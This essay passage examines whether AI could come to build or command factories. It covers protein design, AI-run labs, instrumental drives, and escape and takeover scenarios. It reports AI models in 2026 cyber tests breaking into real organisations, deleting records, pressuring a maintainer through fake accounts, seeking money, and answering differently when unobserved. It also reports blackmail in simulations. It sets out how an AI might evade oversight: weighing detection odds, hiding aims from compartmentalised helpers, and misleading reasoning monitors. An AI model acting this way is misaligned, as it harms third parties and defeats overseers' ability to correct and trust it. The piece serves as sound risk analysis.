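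Yudkowsky and Soares think a designer could do far better than evolution, which has trouble producing anything that needs several changes at once. Suppose a device needs five genes, each carried by a tenth of the population. An engineer can put in all five together, but only one organism in 100,000 would have all five by chance, so the device would rarely be there for natural selection to favor.

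Proteins also suit evolution better than engineering. A protein is a chain of amino acids held in its folded shape only by weak forces, so a mutation can change the shape slightly, and some of these changes are improvements. A designer doesn't need that flexibility and could choose stronger materials. Cells do sometimes make strong bonds, as in lignin, which stiffens wood. But wood is still much weaker than diamond, mostly because its strong bonds are sparse and irregular.

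Yudkowsky and Soares cite aircraft, which carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds, as evidence that engineers can outdo evolution. The comparison holds for strength, but an aircraft can't make another aircraft, and engineers have never matched evolution at building something that copies itself from air, water and sunlight. Cells might therefore be most useful for multiplying, while something else provided the strength.

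Drexler proposed a path of this kind in 1981. Designed proteins would serve as the first molecular machines, holding reactive molecules in position to begin mechanosynthesis. The plan was stuck at its first step for forty years because protein design was so difficult. Drexler argues in AI Prospects that AlphaFold and programs that generate new proteins have removed this obstacle. But he describes the remaining path as long, with several generations of materials and devices still to come, and expects design to be the bottleneck throughout. That last expectation is doubtful, because CBN's work with carbon and silicon suggests that testing could take longer than design, at least once AI does the designing.

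### Designing the molecules

General-purpose language models can now design proteins by reasoning and writing code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to stick to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. In the second test, GPT-6.2 started from molecules that already worked, rewriting the binding loops of six nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies) and of fragments of five antibody drugs.

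*EnzymeRSI* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The system proposed 40 single changes to a light-producing enzyme, including 32 that the researchers had not specified beforehand. It was better at finding good changes than at predicting which would be best. In a separate test on an enzyme that copies DNA, the researchers measured 189 single changes, and an enzyme with one combination of changes worked 31 times as well as its parent on a modified raw material.

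In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University also used an AI model trained on DNA sequences to write whole genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria. The table includes their results. Its figures for OpenAI's tests come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

| What AI designed | Tested | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New proteins that bind to a target | 322 | 35 | 11% |
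| Nanobodies with rewritten binding loops | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Rewritten fragments of antibody drugs | 272 | 179 | 66% |
| Single changes that at least double an enzyme's activity | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Whole genomes of a bacterial virus | about 300 | 16 | about 5% |

The rates measure different things, but AI clearly does better when it starts from a working protein. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist program, reported a 19 per cent success rate for new binding proteins, which GPT-6.2 has not matched. OpenAI's latest internal model scores 43.7 per cent on a computer benchmark, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion, but those designs have not been tested in a laboratory.

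Even an 11 per cent success rate is good enough for many purposes, since testing 26 designs gives about a 95 per cent chance that at least one works. A machine with ten new parts would need perhaps a few hundred tests if each part could be tested separately. If the parts could only be tested together, the chance that all ten worked would be about one in four billion per attempt. An AI designing molecular machines would therefore need ways to test the parts one at a time. Each part would also have to move in step with nine other proteins, which is much harder than sticking to a target.

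Designing these virus genomes is also far short of designing a cell. Each genome has about 5,400 letters of DNA, compared with about 4.6 million for *E. coli*, and the virus has no ribosomes, so it depends on the machinery of the bacterium it infects.

### Getting cells to make them

Companies have used bacteria to make human insulin since around 1980, and getting a cell to produce a foreign protein is now often routine. But a cell may misfold a new protein, break it down, or grow poorly while making it. A computer model that predicted how a whole cell would respond could save engineers much of the trial and error. *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'* (Greenwood, 2026) describes an annual competition meant to bring such a model closer.

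Engineered cells also keep evolving. Making a product that is no use to the cell slows its growth, so mutants that stop making it multiply faster. Suppose the engineered cells double every 60 minutes and the mutants every 50. If one cell in a million starts as a mutant, mutants will make up half the culture after about 100 hours. Industrial producers deal with this by restarting from frozen stocks, among other methods. A factory that had to run for years without people would need to control the mutants automatically, or use cells that couldn't survive without making the product.

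Some producers avoid the problem by using no living cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, technicians break cells open and use the extract, which contains working ribosomes. They add DNA instructions, amino acids and a source of energy, and the ribosomes make the protein in a tube. This is easier to control, but the extract can't copy itself, so somebody has to grow more cells to replace it.

### Laboratories run by AI

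OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a large robotic laboratory in Boston, used cell-free synthesis to test whether an AI could run experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to make one protein as cheaply as possible. They chose a protein that glows green, which makes the yield easy to measure.

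GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and software checked that the robots could make them. The robots combined the ingredients in plates with 384 tiny wells, measured the glow and sent back the results for the next round. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tried almost 30,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with the previous record of $698. It cost about 23 per cent less per litre than the record mixture and yielded 27 per cent more protein.

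People prepared the materials, loaded the machines, and bought many of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. They also changed some of the stock solutions to make the robots' measurements more consistent. Before the fourth round, they improved the cell extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped in that round, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5, although the model had suggested several of the record mixture's ingredients before seeing the paper.

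The final comparison also relied on people, who repeated the best reactions by hand in larger tubes. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture in the plates. A recipe that works in a tiny well may therefore need more development before use on a larger scale.

Michael Jewett, the Stanford professor whose group had set the earlier record, questioned whether the AI or the robots deserved the credit. His students ran 1,231 experiments by hand, about one for every 24 in the robotic laboratory. The Chinese journalist 张 reports in *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计，原定“人机大战”临时改赛制* that Ginkgo responded by organising a contest in which human teams and OpenAI's agents would both use its robots. The contest was planned to run from mid-October 2026 to the end of the year. This is a much better test,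 because neither side gets more experiments by having robots. The later rounds use harder proteins and check whether they fold correctly.

Other evidence suggests that the number of experiments matters a lot, because AI is still poor at choosing them. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. Reilly and colleagues based these criteria on what the laboratory decided, though a different decision might sometimes have been just as good. A one-sentence hint helped the agents, which suggests that their errors came from missing what mattered in the records rather than from gaps in relevant biology knowledge. An AI that can run 30,000 experiments can tolerate many bad choices if each experiment takes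 a day and a drop of liquid, but not if each takes months.

The Ginkgo laboratory already had its robots and software. In November 2026, *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI could also do some of the setup. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra used photographs, equipment details and a goal to build a computer model of a laboratory and write the programs to run it. It then made quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow, using 236 pipetting commands and 19 robot-arm steps. People approved the plan and mixed the starting solutions by hand.

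In another test, the system detected that a device lacked a holder for its vials. It designed one and printed it in plastic, and a robot arm fitted it. The laboratory had made one of its own missing parts, which is a small step towards closure, but it couldn't have made the printer or the arm.

Some of the system's machines still failed without reporting an error, so the agent couldn't tell that anything had gone wrong. An operator had to help find the right depth for a needle, and people had to settle disagreements between agents. Bai and colleagues tested some of the more ambitious tasks, such as carrying racks of samples between workstations, only in simulation. They also worked with chemicals rather than living cells, which can die or become contaminated during an experiment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, also finds that autonomous laboratories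 depend on far more than a language model.

### Working through human hands

An AI without robots could instead tell people what to do. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks without human help. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time.

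Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed more useful for growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without, though this difference could be due to chance. Those with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

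So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, and today's models are much more capable. The result gives good reason to doubt that an AI of that generation could have built much through untrained helpers, as in Yudkowsky's story of a stranger mixing vials. It is weak evidence about what a current AI could do, and even weaker evidence about what one could do by directing experienced technicians, who already have the skills the novices lacked.

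### From proteins to machines

Getting cells to build things that are not alive is the least developed of the abilities an AI would need. It is possible, since cells make bone and trees build wood largely from carbon in the air. Companies have also used bacteria to cement sand into building materials. But people or machines still have to shape these materials into something useful, and nobody has got cells to build an electric motor or a computer chip.

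Yudkowsky and Soares think genes could almost certainly encode tiny manipulators that position individual atoms. Proteins can already hold and move molecules that are not proteins, and the first manipulators could help build better ones from stronger materials. They argue that nature lacks such devices because a half-built arm is useless, so evolution would have no reason to keep it. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the argument from algae no longer applies, because algae show only that cells can copy themselves and make proteins. In another supplement entry, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that researchers are already trying to make synthetic ribosomes, but they also call the specific technologies in their own story speculative.

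Chips are a particular obstacle to an AI becoming independent of people. Today's methods grow silicon crystals at over 1,400 °C, which no cell could survive. Cells might supply fuels, plastics and some of the chemicals that a chip plant uses, but the AI would still need the plant unless it found a completely different way to build computers.

Fast doubling also doesn't last, because food and space soon run out. If they didn't, a single *E. coli* cell weighing a trillionth of a gram would become a tonne after 60 doublings, in less than a day. Open ponds of algae produce roughly 20 grams of dry material per square metre per day, so making 1,000 tonnes a day would take about 50 square kilometres of ponds. Bacteria in tanks need less land, but to produce the same amount they would eat about 2,000 tonnes of sugar a day, or some 80 truckloads. They would also need clean water, cooling and steel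 tanks. Because cells can't make the tanks or the sugar themselves, a biological factory might depend on human industry almost as much as a robot factory does. A small culture could go unnoticed, but industrial production would need ponds or deliveries that people could see.

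## Why would an AI seek factories, and how could it come to command them?

Robot factories, nanofactories and vats of engineered cells would all be hard to set up, and developers are unlikely to train an AI to value them for their own sake. People who expect an AI to seek them anyway usually argue that production would help it achieve almost any other goal.

### Why factories would help with almost any aim

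In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot has no wish to harm anyone, but it can't win while it is switched off, and more computers would let it examine more moves. Omohundro concluded that, unless its designers were very careful, it would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

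Bostrom developed the idea in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final aim, so a very capable AI need not share human values. He also argued that a few intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final ones. These include staying in existence, keeping one's aims unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. Factories would help with most of these aims, because they can make spare parts, better tools and more chips.

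An AI with almost any final aim would have reason to stay switched on and to seek control of factories. Suppose the future could turn out in 100 ways, and switching the AI off leads to only one of them. If the AI's aim is equally likely to favour any of the 100, staying on serves that aim better in 99 cases out of 100. Commanding a factory is similarly useful because it adds to the outcomes the AI could bring about and rules out hardly any.

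But developers train an AI towards particular aims, such as following instructions and accepting correction, and an AI that cared enough about these would let people switch it off. The argument explains why a failure of training could be dangerous, but it is no basis for estimating how often training will fail.

Getting a factory also has to be worth the risk to the AI. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of achieving its aim if it stays within its limits, and a 95 per cent chance if it secretly secures its own chips and electricity. If there is a 10 per cent chance that people catch it and shut it down, the secret plan succeeds only about 86 per cent of the time, so the AI does better by staying within its limits. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, the secret plan succeeds about 94 per cent of the time and becomes the better choice. Whether the same AI is dangerous could therefore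 depend on how good the oversight is.

An AI would have a reason to invest in industry only if its aim lasted for years, or if later copies would keep pursuing it. An AI with an afternoon to repair a program, for example, gains nothing from a factory that would take a year to build.

### Is a rogue AI a contradiction?

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. A chess engine can pursue victory blindly because its goal never changes and it only ever meets legal positions, but the real world keeps producing situations that nobody planned for. Archer and Suhendra think general intelligence includes the ability to step back in such situations and ask whether the plan still makes sense. They conclude that any generally intelligent AI would see that ruining the world for the sake of chess was absurd.

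They put today's language models in the second group and call them "plot extenders", meaning that a model continues whatever story it is in but can't question the story. They think giving a model a robot body wouldn't change this.

However, an AI could understand that people would find its plan absurd and still carry it out, just as a con artist understands what victims want and still cheats them. People who think hard about their lives sometimes decide to pursue power, and reflection might likewise make an AI's aims more consistent without making them kinder. A plot extender could also be dangerous if the plot involved taking over an industry. Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems pose risks. Their argument is more useful as a claim about ability, because an AI that couldn't question a failing plan would probably run a large industry badly.

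Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize, object on different grounds in "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" (2025). They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on stories and analogies, and make a case that nothing people observe in today's AI could count against. Misbehavior would be taken to confirm the danger, while good behavior could be explained by saying that the AI is too weak to rebel or is waiting for a better moment.

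This complaint is fair when a forecast explains every result equally well, but the calculation above leads to a prediction that researchers can test. An AI that behaves well only because it might get caught should behave worse when getting caught seems less likely. Researchers can test this by varying how closely an AI seems to be watched. In 2026, developers also got some unplanned evidence about what models do when they reach systems that nobody meant them to access.

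### The incidents of 2026

Since July 2026, several developers have disclosed that AI models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, the model has to break into a target computer and retrieve hidden data, and the attack should stay inside a simulated network. The table lists the main cases.

| Tester | AI | What it did | How it reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
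| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Testers' mistake |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Testers' mistake |
| Anthropic | An internal research model | Entered outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real | Testers' mistake |
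| Anthropic | An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered outsiders' systems after it failed to abort its task | Testers' mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 | Submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer | Testers allowed it |
| OpenAI | Several models | Entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Models broke out of the test environment |
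| Meta | One model | Exploited a weakness at another company | Testers' mistake |

Google's Gemini model also entered three companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express's "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI" (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond AISI's test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 attempts against outsiders during the institute's tests. In its October account, AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

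Milder cases happened outside security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing restrictions on other sites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

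### What the developers concluded

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed Anthropic's first three cases and treated them mostly as operational failures. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, and the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

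Anthropic now blames two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. To test the first, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without the rest of its context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Anthropic also restarted the original run with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

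*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from a simulated recreation of AISI's case. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Other developers' models showed similar but less marked results.

These findings fit Archer and Suhendra's description of a plot extender fairly well. Mythos 5 took each new sign that the situation was real to be part of the exercise. Anthropic's research model fits less well because it eventually questioned the story and stopped. That may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns.

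It's unclear whether newer models are safer. In Anthropic's recreation of its own case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This suggests that developers can train away at least part of the problem. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's newer model made such attacks more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results come from simulations, where a model may behave differently because it recognises that the situation isn't real.

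### Do the incidents reveal long-term aims?

Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had any goal beyond its assigned task, worked with other models or tried to hide what it had done. The models had been told to attack a target, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

One detail does resemble Omohundro's prediction. Mythos 5 needed to pay for something to continue, so it looked for money, although it didn't get any. Nobody had trained it to value money, but money was useful for the task. Each run lasted only about 10 to 34 hours, though, so the models had no use for anything as slow as a factory. The incidents are good evidence that an AI will sometimes cross a boundary to get something it needs, but hardly any evidence about whether it would keep one aim for years and build up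 resources to pursue it.

When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see the answer. This is weak evidence that its good behaviour depends on who is watching, but its answers were inconsistent in other ways too.

Simulations provide more direct evidence of models pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe cases in which a model disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human coworker. In earlier experiments, models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. These cases show that models can act on such motives under the right conditions, but not how often those conditions arise outside simulations. Anthropic also reports that newer models misbehave much less in the original blackmail tests.

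### Owners could hand over production

A factory's owners might put an AI in charge themselves, so it might never need to break in. Suppose a manufacturer sells a product for $100 that costs $94 to make. If a rival with an AI-run plant can sell the same product for $90, the manufacturer loses $4 on every sale at that price until it automates too. That pressure could lead its managers to hand control to an AI even though they may have doubts about it.

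The best-known story of such a handover is "AI 2027" (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In its darker ending, an American company finds evidence that its best AI is misaligned but keeps using it because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The next version wins the trust of officials. The United States and China each let their AIs build robots and factories in special economic zones because each fears what the other will do. Once the robot economy can run without people, the AIs kill them.

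Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that a company with superintelligence would buy car factories, or form partnerships with their owners, and convert them to make robots. It would want mining robots, construction robots and machine tools as well as humanoids, since all help build more factories. At first, he said, it would also hire millions of people. He expected AI to learn to control robots very quickly but thought that producing enough of them would take longer. That fits Denain and Rivière's estimates of robot production.

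By then, Kokotajlo's median forecast for human-level AI had moved from 2027 to 2029, partly because a METR study found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers. METR's 2026 finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic weakens that reason for the later date. But the dates matter less here than the pressure from rivals, which could lead to the same handover even in 2035.

There is already good evidence for this pressure in software. Claude leads part of Anthropic's research and development, and Anthropic allowed this without being tricked or threatened. Factories have moved much more slowly, because owners would have to trust an AI with expensive machinery, and a mistake can kill a worker or destroy a furnace. The handover could still speed up once robots became useful enough. Even without robots, an AI could take over most of the decisions in a plant, such as what to order and when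 to stop for repairs, because they are office work.

Building new factories would be the most visible way for an AI to gain production capacity, because factories need permits, suppliers and large electricity connections, and companies usually promote their automation to investors. The AI's aims would be much harder to see. An inspector could visit a plant every week and find nothing wrong, because even a misaligned AI would have good reason to run it well.

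Kokotajlo also points out that there might be only one to five leading companies, each with a million copies of one to three AIs. If so, about ten "minds" would make nearly all the important decisions. Human managers have different faults and can report one another, but if copies of one AI ran a thousand plants, every copy would share that AI's flaws.

### People could carry out its instructions

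An AI without robots could pay people to do physical work. Kokotajlo imagines a superintelligence coaching untrained workers through their phones as they build a factory. The work would look like any other construction job. Most employees never meet the owner of the firm they work for, and these workers might not know or care that an AI had chosen the design.

The evidence for this is weaker than for a willing handover. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage at biology tasks. A later model watching through a camera could do better, since it could correct workers' technique as well as answer their questions. It would still have to pay the workers, and Mythos 5's failed search for money suggests that an AI working alone can struggle to find the funds. An AI with access to a company's bank account wouldn't have this problem.

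An AI could pressure people into helping it instead of paying them. In AISI's test, the model used fake accounts to try to manipulate a real person, who didn't know about the test, into accepting harmful code. The attempt caused no harm. Threatening people would be riskier for an AI than paying them, because a frightened person has a good reason to call the police.

A secret project would also get harder to hide as it took on more helpers. If each helper had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10 per cent with ten helpers and more than 99 per cent with 500. This assumes that the helpers decide independently and know that something is wrong. An AI could keep them from knowing by giving each person a harmless-looking piece of the work.

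An AI might therefore be able to set up a small biology laboratory through helpers without attracting much attention. It couldn't build a humanoid robot industry in secret, because that would take tens of thousands of construction workers. It would need an ordinary company as cover, with real customers and accounts. People would then be able to see the project, but would have to work out what it was for.

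### It could gain access that nobody gave it

The 2026 incidents are direct evidence that AI models can enter systems without permission, but they have much less bearing on whether an AI could run a factory that way. A hacked factory would still need workers, deliveries and somebody to pay the bills. The staff would notice if the line began making something no customer had ordered, and they could cut the power. An intruder could damage a plant in minutes but would need months without interference to get useful production from it.

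That could change in a highly automated plant with few staff, where the computers also handle purchasing. Even then, the AI would probably gain more by using its access to get money or information, then hiring people or buying machines openly. A break-in is more likely to be one step in a longer plan than a way to take over an industry.

Such a step could go unnoticed for a long time. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed it. A later search of some 481 million records found no other case as serious, which suggests that such cases are rare but not that they are noticed quickly. AISI's security team was faster, spotting unusual data transfers in July while the evaluation was still under way, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

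Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored". Anthropic's tests partly support this. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too. People guarding a factory would do better to check what the machines are making than to rely on an AI's explanation.

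A willing handover looks the most likely of the three possibilities to give an AI control of large-scale production. It needs no secrecy, and the AI would be backed by the owners' money and legal rights. Hired helpers matter more for a small project, such as a biological laboratory, and unauthorised access could help with projects of either size.

### Losing control without a hostile act

People could also lose control by handing over production to AIs that do exactly what their users ask. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because both need people. Employers need workers, firms need customers with wages to spend, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over most of this work, people would lose much of the influence that comes from being needed.

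Losses in one area could then cause losses in another. A company that no longer needed workers would have less to fear from a strike and more money for lobbying. A government that collected most of its taxes from automated industry would depend less on the public's goodwill. This could happen without any AI seeking power, so making each AI more obedient to its user wouldn't prevent it.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and notes that leading developers typically test their models for abilities related to the sudden kind. Gradual loss of control would be hard to detect by testing one model, because it depends on how millions of companies and officials use many models.

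One objection to the idea of gradual disempowerment is that people would still own the factories and could still vote. If automation made them much richer, they might have more control over their lives than they do now. Oil states offer a rough comparison, because their governments can also raise money without much help from the public. Many are autocracies, but Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests that gradual disempowerment is a real danger but not inevitable, and that people would need to settle who controls automated industry before they depended on it.

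If factories needed more workers early in an industrial explosion, as Binder expects, those workers would have unusual power to set conditions, though they would soon begin to lose it. They might see little reason to use that power, because wages would be rising and the AI would be causing no trouble.

People would lose control as shutting down AI-run plants became more harmful. If the plants made a tenth of a country's food and medicine, voters could decide to shut them down and put up with the shortages. If the plants made nine-tenths and few people still knew how to do the work, the same decision could cause a famine.

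## When would people no longer be able to switch it off?

An AI that made most of a country's food could still depend on people for every spare part. Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay published in January 2026 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes AI that would not depend on people at all. AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they rely on, are self-sufficient in this sense if they could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every person had suddenly died.

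Such a system would have to do all of this without help:

- generate electricity, and keep the power stations and lines working
- make chips, starting from very pure quartz
- mine raw materials, and find new sources or substitutes as the old ones run out
- repair or replace whatever wears out, including the robots that do the repairs
- solve new problems, such as a geomagnetic storm or the heat and pollution from its own factories

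At first the AI could add copies just by making its software more efficient, but further growth would eventually need more mines and factories.

Skill alone isn't enough to meet the definition. If an AI could run power stations but people still ran them all, and those people suddenly died, the AI might lose electricity before it could build enough robots. Cotra expects this gap between what AI can do and what it is used for to last no more than a couple of years, because AI and chip companies will automate their own work as fast as they can. That seems reasonable for chip plants but may be too short for mines and power grids, whose owners have many other customers and less reason to hurry.

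### Ten years or fifty?

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate in Asterisk magazine between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

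Lee's scepticism comes partly from reporting on robots. Six years earlier, Lee had visited a university where wheeled robots made by Starship delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't name a hardware breakthrough they lacked, and suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profits held them back. This is a good warning against assuming that a working prototype will soon become an industry. It's a weaker guide to chipmaking, where customers already want more chips than the factories can supply.

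Cotra and Lee disagree about whether the main problem with today's humanoid robots is their hardware or their control software. Lee, like Brooks, emphasizes the difficulty of building hands, and points out that dancing is easier for robots than picking something up without crushing it. Cotra, like Binder, thinks software is the larger obstacle, as it was for self-driving cars. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, suggested that robot hands might compensate for poor touch by combining sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to compensate for cameras that are worse than the human eye.

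Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs. An AI that built its own factories could design its machines to suit such robots from the start, but it would still have to maintain the old mines and power lines until it had replaced them.

Lee worries as much about robots needing repairs as about their hands. No employer would want a robot whose elbow motor wore out every week. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

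An AI without people, however, would only need its robots to do more work than it took to maintain them. A robot that worked around the clock for a week before breaking down would do 168 hours of work. If repairing it took 10 hours of robot labour, including making the new motor, repairs would use about 6 per cent of the fleet's time. If it took 150 hours, repairs would use nearly 90 per cent, leaving little for mining or building. A robot could therefore be too unreliable to sell but still good enough for self-sufficiency. But companies are unlikely to build millions of robots that nobody wants to buy, so the cost problem Lee raises could still delay self-sufficiency.

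Much of the knowledge that keeps chip plants running is in their workers' heads. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that AI companies will have trained their systems on this work by then, since chip plants would pay well for it. A more capable AI might also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn from its mistakes.

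Lee suspects that chip plants have already automated most of their routine work, and that the remaining work is irregular, such as knowing why one machine malfunctions at night. Current AI is not very good at similar judgements, as Reilly and colleagues found with laboratory records. But an AI wouldn't have to copy today's plants exactly. Electron-beam machines can draw very fine circuits directly onto silicon and are simpler than the most advanced optical equipment, but they are too slow to compete commercially. An AI with no competitors could build a great many of them and accept the slow pace.

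The last disagreement is over how many people an AI would need if robots did most of the work. Cotra can imagine millions of robots with only thousands of people doing the jobs robots can't. Lee thinks the number of people would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because those jobs are in so many different places. For example, someone has to be at the mine in Chile when its machinery jams, and someone else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable.

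Suppose 30 million people now do the work that keeps AI running, and robots take over 99 per cent of it. The remaining work would fill 300,000 jobs. But if that work were spread over half a million sites, and each site needed one person nearby, the AI would depend on at least 500,000 people. Better robots would reduce that number only by removing the last human task at a site, so it could fall slowly for years and then quickly.

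A shortage of robots seems unlikely to rule out Cotra's date. If robots became capable enough in 2027 to create the demand, manufacturers would have made millions of humanoids well before 2036 at the production rates that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. Irregular work is harder to forecast, and nobody has evidence that would exclude Lee's much later date. Full self-sufficiency within ten years would require robotics, chipmaking, mining and repair all to go well at once, so the chance is probably somewhat below Cotra's estimate. But Lee's median of 50 years leaves little room for AI to speed up the engineering. Cotra also thinks engineered cells or microscopic machines could make an AI self-sufficient, and might do so sooner than robots would, while Lee suspects that they would take decades to develop.

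### Control could go first

Lee accepts that an AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with it. But an AI with enough human supporters could hold power while still relying on them to mine its ore and repair its machines, much as human rulers do.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes how AIs no smarter than people might reach a point where people couldn't switch them off. Human allies could rent land and servers for them, so that the sites officially belonged to people. The AIs could then acquire enough weapons to make governments hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries today. Karnofsky estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred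 million copies of it for a year, so the AIs would have plenty of workers for jobs done on a computer.

Karnofsky accepts that people could still attack or shut down the main server sites if the AIs' plan became obvious early enough. The AIs would be weakest while gathering allies and equipment, and any site they held would still need electricity and parts from outside.

Withholding parts would stop the AI only slowly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, estimates that data-centre processors last about five to seven years. If an AI's chips lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, about a sixth would wear out in the first year of an embargo. Software improvements could easily make up for that loss if they continued at their recent pace.

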